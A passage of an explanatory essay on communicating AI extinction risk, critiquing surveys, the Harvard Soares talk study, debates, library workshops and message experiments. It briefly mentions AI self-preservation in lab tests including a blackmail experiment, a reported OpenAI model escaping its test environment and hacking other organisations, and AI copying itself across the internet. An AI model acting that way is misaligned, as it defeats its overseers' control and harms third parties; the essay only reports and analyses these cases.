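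Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She wrote that only 162 people had answered the question and that, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out, 81 of them gave 10% or more. She also objected that the wording was vague, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey, and that AI Impacts was funded by organisations interested in long-term AI risks.

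The small number is a weaker objection than it sounds. AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents, so the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25/162) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points either way. The result also held up. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same question to 661 researchers in 2023, and 51% gave at least 10%. A peer-reviewed journal published that work in 2025. The wording did matter, though, since only 38% of researchers gave at least 10% when the question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example.

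Nonresponse is a bigger problem. Of the researchers AI Impacts invited, 17% replied, and half of those, or 8.5% of everyone invited, gave 10% or more. If everyone had replied, the share giving 10% or more could have been anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the others did, to 91.5%, if all of them did.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, gives reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think the replies were not so lopsided. The invitation did not mention risk, and few people who started the survey dropped out. In 2023, researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5%, but it is less useful for judging the effect of people who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, told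 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. Grace thinks such refusals are too rare to matter much.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. If he is right, even an accurate summary of what researchers believe is weak evidence about what AI will do.

A speaker who wanted to reassure the same audience could have used the same survey. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and Grace and colleagues report that 59% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in a different survey, only about 3% of researchers raised an existential threat when they said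 in their own words what worried them most about AI. These results are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about how people misuse AI today.

The loose wording gave critics material for years. After Tristan Harris praised the documentary *The AI Doc* in 2026, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) that his earlier work was "full of misinformation" and that his endorsement was a warning sign. She had been hostile from the start, so her reaction doesn't show how his reputation changed among neutral listeners. But saying "half of the researchers who answered" instead of "half of AI researchers" would have removed much of her case, and it is only two words longer.

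### The Harvard study

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a live audience a version of the broader AI Impacts question. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

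About 180 people attended the event. In an anonymous online survey, 129 people answered before it and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

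The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract gives only the medians. Both measures are correct, but the median exaggerates the change because respondents chose ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose 40–60% as 50% and everyone who chose 60–80% as 70%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer, so if 44 people are above 60% and one more crosses it, the median jumps by 20 points. The mean is a better guide to how far the audience moved, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

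People who knew less beforehand moved more. The counts below follow from the percentages that Kestin and Soares report.

| Had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Same answer | Moved down | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

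One further person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to engage with the counterarguments, but they call the finding tentative. That caution is warranted, because if each of the two experts who changed was as likely to go up as down, both would go down a quarter of the time. The experts were also self-described. The finding that eight of the ten didn't change is more reliable, and it is what one would expect of people who had heard the arguments before.

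Even the pattern across the whole table may partly arise because respondents rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard many surprising arguments might underestimate how much they had known before, and someone who was unmoved might overestimate it. Asking the question as people arrived would have prevented this.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this result, which means that one hypothesis predicts the data 3,734 times better than another. The hypothesis it beats is that people who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, like a tossed coin. On that view, any particular sequence of 29 ups and 6 downs has a probability of (1/2)³⁵. The winning hypothesis is that each person who changes goes up with probability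 29/35, or about 83%. The ratio is then

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The arithmetic is right, but nobody had predicted 83%. Kestin and Soares took the figure from the result, and it is the value that makes the result most likely. A hypothesis chosen this way nearly always fits better than a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads 7 times out of 10, the same method gives a ratio of 2.3 to 1 against the coin being fair. With 35 people, the chosen hypothesis always fits better, because an odd number can't split evenly.

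It is fairer to fix the prediction before looking. Someone who had predicted that 80% of changes would be upward would get a ratio of about 3,400 to 1, but someone who had predicted 60% would get only 52 to 1. Someone with no idea could give equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%. Averaging over all of them gives

2³⁵ ÷ (36 × 1,623,160) ≈ 588

where 1,623,160 is the number of ways to pick which 6 of the 35 people moved down. Choosing the hypothesis afterwards therefore inflated the ratio about sixfold. A researcher who was sure in advance that most changes would be upward could leave out the rates below one half, which roughly doubles the 588.

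The inflation is worse in small groups. For the people who had heard a little, the reported ratio is 512 to 1, because all nine who changed moved up. The best-fitting hypothesis is therefore that such people always move up, which few researchers would have proposed in advance. With equal weights, the ratio is 51 to 1.

Even 588 to 1 is strong evidence against chance, but a more worrying possibility is that people moved up to be polite to the speaker. The ratio would be the same if all 29 had done so for that reason. The formula also treats the 35 people's responses as independent, although they sat in one hall and heard each other's questions.

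### Other explanations for the shift

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of 50% was ten times what AI researchers had given in 2023, though the added assumption that companies would be unimpeded probably raised it. Respondents who knew little about the topic started at about the same level as the rest. A more sceptical audience could shift further towards concern, but may also be less willing to change its views.

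Dropout could also have affected the result. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been less impressed than those who stayed. To cancel the upward shift, at least 23 of the 40 would have had to move down and none up, which is hard to believe when only 35 of the 89 who answered both surveys moved at all. But dropout could easily have exaggerated the effect. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average shift across all 129 people falls from 6.4 points to 4.4.

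Demand effects are harder to rule out. Everyone in the hall knew which answer Soares would prefer, and they took the second survey while he was still the focus of the event. Anonymity helps, as Kestin and Soares say, but people can want to please a speaker who will never see their names. Some pressure also works the other way, because people who remember their answers from an hour earlier may repeat them to seem consistent.

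Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. It may be, but an hour with a fluent speaker could make people feel surer even if they learned nothing. The survey didn't test whether they understood the argument.

Surveys taken before and after a talk need a control group to separate the effect of the talk from that of the setting, and a later follow-up to show whether any shift in opinion lasted. Hovland and Weiss found that the persuasive advantage of a trusted source had disappeared within four weeks.

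Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin chaired the discussion, so both had reasons to hope for an effect. Their paper discloses most of its weaknesses and reports the experts whose views moved in the opposite direction to the one hoped for, so there is no sign that anything was hidden. But researchers who want to find an effect have less reason to look for ways it might be false. An outside team might have added a control group or put the means in the abstract.

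### Debates

At Harvard, the audience heard the counterarguments from a moderator, who had invited the speaker to answer them. In a formal debate, the sceptics have their own advocates. The audience usually votes on a motion before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support between the two votes wins.

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against. About 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start, and 92% said they could change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a 3-point swing against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners even though most of the audience still supported it.

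A swing this small may mean nothing. The closing vote failed in the hall, so the organisers collected votes by email, and a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that some people may never have sent theirs. If a few more supporters than opponents forgot, that alone could produce a 3-point swing. A yes-or-no vote also misses changes in how likely people think extinction is. Someone who goes from thinking it 40% likely to thinking it 5% likely may vote yes both times, since a 5% chance is still a threat. Partisans can also help their side by voting against it at the start and for it at the end.

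Still, warnings from two famous scientists did not move this audience towards concern when two other scientists answered them. The Harvard result might have been smaller if LeCun had taken Kestin's place. But the debate took place nearly three years earlier, and AI had improved a great deal in between, so he might not have reduced it.

A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* blamed the delivery. They thought that the panicky style of some campaigners doesn't work on audiences, but that Bengio and Tegmark avoided it so carefully that their case became vague, with no clear step-by-step account of how a catastrophe would happen. This is one listener's opinion, but talk of "strong" and "moderate" messages can miss that a speaker can be calm and still be specific.

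The wording of a motion also affects what a vote measures. Later that year, the Soho Forum (2023) debated whether AI poses a threat to humanity's survival "that must be actively addressed". A single vote on that motion would not show whether a listener accepted the threat but rejected the action, or wanted precautions against a danger they thought unlikely.

### Workshops in libraries

The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American nonprofit, runs workshops for people who may never have thought about AI safety. The usual 90-minute session combines a short talk, live demonstrations and forecasting exercises. The project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026) reports more than 50 library workshops and more than 1,000 patrons, or about 20 people per workshop. The Chicago Public Library offered versions for a general audience and for older adults. Attendance varies a lot. The project's events page lists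 121 people for one online session and four for one at a library in Washington.

These audiences are small, but a free library class on AI probably draws a broader mix of people than a Harvard lecture on extinction. The class is also more interactive. In the slides for AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), the presenter shows a CivAI demonstration and asks participants to guess, for example, whether an AI system will copy itself across the internet like a virus before 2030. The next slide gives the 80% forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. Participants also discuss whether anyone should build AI that matches people at everything. At the end they get a list of courses and advice to call their representatives, which is the kind of practical step that messages should include under Witte's model.

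The group's description of a policy workshop says it does not take a simple "AI good" or "AI bad" position, and the slides do include tumour detection and protein research. But the evidence on risk is one-sided, and some of it is wrong or careless. One slide says that 2,700 researchers gave an average 14.4% chance of extinction. A few very high answers can raise an average, and the medians were 5% to 10%. The slide also leaves out disempowerment, as "The AI Dilemma" did, and attributes a single quoted sentence to six people, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. On another slide, the group claims that AI systems protect themselves "in real life" but cites laboratory tests, among them the blackmail experiment, although Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

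Library patrons are unlikely to check any of this, but a journalist or a sceptical professor easily could, and any errors would embarrass the library as well as the workshop. The corrections would barely weaken the workshop's case, since a median of 5% to 10% is alarming enough.

The slides include a count of patrons but no data on what they believed before or after. Noah Wilson, who later helped organise such workshops, measured reactions in an earlier pilot. People spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. At Harvard, only 33% raised their estimates after an hour. The difference probably has more to do with the questions than the messages. Wilson's participants were asked how they thought they had changed, which tells them that the questioner has change in mind. Kestin and Soares used a better method: they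 asked the same question before and after and calculated the change themselves.

### Separating the talk from the room

To supply the missing control group, researchers could randomly assign everyone who signs up for a lecture to one of four groups. One group hears the AI talk in the hall, and another hears a talk of the same length about volcanoes in a similar hall. The other two groups watch recordings alone at home, one of the AI talk and the other of the volcano talk. All four groups answer the same questions about AI before and after the talks.

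Suppose the average estimate of AI risk rises by 6 points after the AI talk in the hall and 2 after the volcano talk there, and by 3 and 1 at home. The AI talk then has an effect of 4 points in the hall and 2 at home, and being in the room adds

(6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2

points on these invented figures. The Harvard organisers recorded their event and put it online, so the home version would have needed little extra work.

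One evening would not provide enough people. If 180 people were split into four groups of 45, and 33% moved up after the AI talk but 15% after the volcano talk, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 17 points. The researchers could barely detect the effect of the talk, and the effect of the room would be smaller still. They would need to repeat the experiment on many evenings, preferably with different speakers so that the results did not reflect only Soares's effect on an audience.

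Surveys should also include questions about how honest and expert the audience finds the speaker, and whether it thinks the speaker profits from the message. The Harvard survey didn't include these questions, so it can't show whether Soares convinced people but lost some of their trust in doing so. An outside polling firm could ask the questions some weeks later, mixed with others about schools and transport to make their purpose less obvious.

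A simpler version would suit library workshops. When more people sign up than a session can hold, the organisers could draw lots to decide who attends this month and who attends next month, then survey everyone just before the later session. Those still waiting would be the control group. This group would matter most in a month like September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post brought extinction estimates to millions of people, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Anyone who had attended a workshop that August would probably have been more worried by October even without it.

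## Controlled experiments on AI risk messages

Online experiments can include the control group that the Harvard study lacked, but they usually leave out the speaker. Participants see a few headlines or pages on a screen, often with no name attached, so we learn more about how warnings affect beliefs than about how they affect the reputations of the people who give them.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

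The largest experiment tests the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into premises, including that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and that these effects distract from present harms. Either premise could be false. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from fixing biased software.

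A simpler version of the complaint is about individuals rather than companies and institutions. People might worry less about bias or job losses once they start worrying about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this version on 10,800 people in three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

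Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits for capability, likelihood and impact. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of it within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The extinction headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the complaint is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms.

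| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes go the other way. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the first change in the table was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

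That fall is the best evidence for the complaint, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The two impact results average −0.16, with a margin of error of about ±0.2 based on a rough calculation from the published p-values, so a slight distraction on this one measure remains possible. The third experiment alone makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely for any of the three ratings.

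Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take the question literally, or the scale did not go high enough to show the difference.

These results do not refute the complaint about institutions. A participant filling in a questionnaire can give every harm a nine out of ten, but a newspaper's front page and a research budget have fixed sizes, and a congressional staffer with half an hour a year for AI has to choose which harms to spend it on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that the experiment leaves open. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes was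 careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and called the distraction claim untrue.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI regulation, whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI, and how powerful they thought AI was, but the article does not report the results. Answers to the last question would have helped test the charge that warnings of extinction work as advertising.

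### Whole articles and videos

Headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point. Longer items may move it more, though the evidence is weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, surveyed people before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. In December 2022, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis showed such items to 500 Americans and Dutch people, as she describes in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. The items included television reports about Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

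Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. Georgiadis also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause extinction. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, people counted as aware of the risk only if they mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting, and "technology" was too vague to count. Awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

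This measure could only go up, because Georgiadis counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect. Some people answer differently when asked the same question twice, so even an irrelevant article would have produced a small apparent gain. But this can't explain much of the 40%, since few people named AI to begin with. Demand effects are a bigger concern, because participants listed threats to humanity again right after watching or reading about one.

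In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven news items and 350 Americans, 50 for each item. This time it also asked about concern, which rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The share who named AI before seeing a news item had risen from 6.9% to 12.3% in four months. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reported.

The Observatory concluded that trusted news outlets have more effect. Awareness rose in 52% of participants who saw an item from *The Economist* and in about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which participants trusted less. However, the items also differed in content. One of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, which is a different message from an article on how to stop AI from going rogue.

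Two of the items were articles in *Time*. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting AI development down, raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Barten and Yampolskiy's article on uncontrollable AI raised it by about 4. Trust in the outlet can't explain this difference, since both appeared in the same magazine. Concern rose by 1.3 points after each article. Each had 50 readers, so this could be due to chance, but it suggests that a stronger message can raise people's estimates more than a milder one does without worrying them more.

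In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people read three warnings. They ended with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether people could lose control of AI did not clearly change, but the sample was too small to rule out a change. They held developers and users about as responsible for harm as before, and their expectations about AI replacing human workers barely changed.

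The finding on safety testing is less certain than it appears, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition. Confidence may have appeared to fall only because the second set of questions prompted gloomier answers. The other four groups read neutral texts and answered the same two sets. Comparing the doomsday readers with these groups would remove the problem, but the published test uses only the doomsday readers' own change. The finding on society does not have this problem, because it comes from a single question about AI's overall effect.

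### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and each time chose the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different messages, and had to choose between them rather than give them all high marks. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth out of six.

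A ranking can't show that a message fails, because one theme would still come last even if all 18 made people more willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs, concern or trust changed. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and they argue in the same paper for campaigning on everyday harms, so they had a stake in the result.

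They give three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The first reason fits their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and when focus group participants discussed children, they kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide. The third reason fits much better, and it agrees with the climate research in which everyday images engaged people more than frightening ones.

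Arguments that seem compelling to people in the field may not seem so to outsiders. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that...* reports four small polls on arguments for AI risk. Its authors had collected such arguments and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. They found the results "very confusing".

AI experts are also hard to persuade, or at least hard to test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Three were about risk: an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the problem of keeping AI under control, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several technologies. The control was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level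 AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and no reading was clearly more effective than the others.

Field suggests that people on both sides hold robust worldviews that resist change. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 experts got as far as the later questions, or about 22 for each reading. Their answers to the statement on catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly

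1.96 × 1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.7

points, or somewhat less if one compares each person's change. An effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found, about a quarter of a point, would have been invisible.

Field's other explanation for scepticism is unfamiliarity. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching experts the concept would worry them.

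### Changing the messenger

There seem to be no published experiments in which different readers are told that the same warning about AI comes from a company head, an academic, a former employee or a nonprofit. There also seem to be none that tell only some readers that the speaker profits from the warning. Arguments about the motives of AI companies therefore have to rely on related evidence.

The study closest in subject is Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which describes focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. It covers two rounds of "dial tests", in which participants register their reactions as they hear a script. In the first round, the research firm argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing,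 but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious dropped the three names and told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

This could mean that company heads are poor messengers, at least for conservatives. But the change of script was not randomized, and Engagious changed other things too, such as admitting that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. A true story might also persuade people more than an appeal to any authority, including professors. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

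*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the experiment closest in design. In it, 2,142 Americans received either no news or good or bad news about AI's energy use, attributed to scientists or journalists. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The bad news lowered the average rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a news article. The good news raised it by about 20 points from either source. Bad news also increased support for regulating AI companies, by about 5 points on a similar scale. Whether the news came from scientists or journalists made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, the appeal of a fridge with AI in it.

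The experiment shows that swapping one respectable, impersonal source for another changes little, but the messenger may still matter for AI. The two versions of each text were nearly identical apart from phrases such as "a recent scientific study" and "a recent news article", and the news article was itself about research. Neither source had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The experiment did not compare sources as different as a professor and the head of OpenAI.

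The best evidence on how a suspected motive affects persuasion comes from a chatbot experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). It involved 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources hostile to their own party. The strongest version of this cue also showed Altman with a politician from the other party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

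Without a cue, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest cue, it fell by 0.86, so the cue removed

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The milder cue removed 23%. Both did more damage than a notice that AI models can be biased in no particular direction, so a general disclaimer seems to matter less than the suspicion that a source is against you. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

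Participants who saw the strongest cue stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. This suggests that a distrustful audience will look for holes in a speaker's case. A speaker with a good case may still persuade them, but a loosely worded statistic will do more harm to it.

The result fits the earlier Bayesian example, in which a suspected motive weakens a warning without turning it into evidence of safety. But the effect could be larger or smaller than 28% when an AI company's financial interest is disclosed and people suspect its warning is advertising. The experiment tested suspicion of a partisan opponent, not a business, and its chatbot was trying to correct views about economics, not to frighten people.

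*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has a design that would suit the missing experiment. Participants spoke with an AI model that tried to change their views. Before the conversation, some read nothing and others read a general warning about AI persuasion. In the second study, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. All participants rated their belief and their trust in AI before and after. Comparing the same three groups would show whether disclosure matters if a company's warning about extinction replaced the conversation and the company's revenue replaced the model's motives.

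### Why belief alone can't show a loss of credibility

Suppose a calm warning and an alarming one each raise readers' estimate of a danger by 6 points, but 60% of readers trust the speaker after the calm warning and only 45% after the alarming one. An experiment that asks only about the danger would find no difference between them. The difference would appear when the speaker later says something else. If that message shifts only the readers who trust the speaker, and shifts them by 10 points, the average shift across all readers is 6 points for the calm speaker and 4.5 for the alarming one.

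An average can also hide people whom a warning has driven away. If 80% of readers move up by 10 points and 20% move down by 10 because they feel manipulated, the average change is still

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

points. Belief and trust can come apart in a single person too, as when someone believes a founder's warning and likes the founder less for it.

The studies measured several kinds of belief and attitude, but hardly ever trust in whoever was speaking.

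| Study | What chance decided | What participants rated | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines, or none | Belief in harms and how serious they would be | Not measured |
| Georgiadis | No control group | Belief, policy views | In kinds of media |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | No control group | Belief, concern, support for a moratorium | In the outlet |
| Hou and colleagues | Texts | Beliefs about AI | Not measured |
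| Trippenbach and colleagues | Sets of messages | Which message was most compelling | Not measured |
| Field | Readings | Belief, plausibility of the text | Not measured |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Content and messenger | Belief, policy support, buying plans | In scientists and media, beforehand |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Cue about bias | Belief | In AI chatbots generally |

In the last of these, the strongest cue also reduced general trust in AI chatbots by a tenth of a standard deviation. That drop was small compared with the 28% loss of persuasion, so measuring only general trust would have underestimated the cue's effect.

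In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating, that were either all about AI or all about other science. Participants trusted the AI advances less than the other scientific advances, by 0.75 of a standard deviation for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. None of the items was written as a warning, but the AI items made people more afraid, and this fear was associated with part of the lower trust.

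Part of the gap may come from comparing products with research, rather than from AI itself. The dating items compared chatbot companions with research on the brain chemistry of love, and the language items compared GPT-4 with research on how babies learn to speak. People can have reasons to distrust a product that don't apply to a finding about babies. The medical items were the fairest match, comparing a cancer-detecting algorithm with a new kind of cancer drug, and the gap was smallest there. An exhibition that lowers visitors' trust in AI may still raise their trust in its curator.

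*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on how to warn people who ask chatbots about their health, separates trust in AI from people's confidence that they can tell when to rely on it. Experiments on extinction warnings could make a similar distinction by adding the questions about the speaker that the Harvard survey lacked. Researchers could also test the speaker's credibility without asking about it, by having the same speaker give a second message on an unrelated subject, such as flu vaccines, and measuring whether people who had heard a more alarming first message were harder to persuade.

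Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a written warning moves belief by 0.28 points, as the extinction headlines did, and a disclosed motive removes 28% of that. The difference to detect is then only about 0.08 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the usual rule of thumb for having an 80% chance of detecting it gives

16 × (1 / 0.08)² = 2,500

people for each version of the message, or 10,000 for four messengers. DiGiuseppe and Robison needed only about 540 per group because their conversations changed minds so much more than a headline does. Researchers who want to compare a chief executive with a professor would therefore do better to use a long interview or a full talk, which is also closer to how people meet these speakers.

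## Advocacy campaigns and the dispute over how strong a warning should be

Campaigners have had to choose how strongly to warn people about AI without experiments measuring the drawbacks of a strong warning. Some start by saying that AI could kill everyone. Others prefer to talk about jobs, children or stolen artwork, and a few think that talk of extinction helps the companies they oppose. Signatures, marches, book sales and draft laws show who responded to a campaign, but rarely whom it put off.

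### Open letters and street protest

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Nearly 14,000 people signed within days, according to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. The institute published the pause letter in March 2023, but none of the leading companies heeded it. In October 2025, it released another open letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that this would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

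PauseAI, founded in 2023, calls people to street protests for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. On 28 February 2026, it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with a new group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong. Still, PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher thought the turnout was decent but pointed out that the offices were closed because it was a Saturday, and "nobody was about".

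The marchers Transformer met included picture-book illustrators who thought AI was stealing their work, people worried about the water that data centres use, and a computer scientist who feared being turned into paper clips by AI. Pull the Plug tries to unite people with such different concerns. A former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion founded the group in late 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop. According to Real Media's *Pull The Plug*, the group opposes the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not AI itself.

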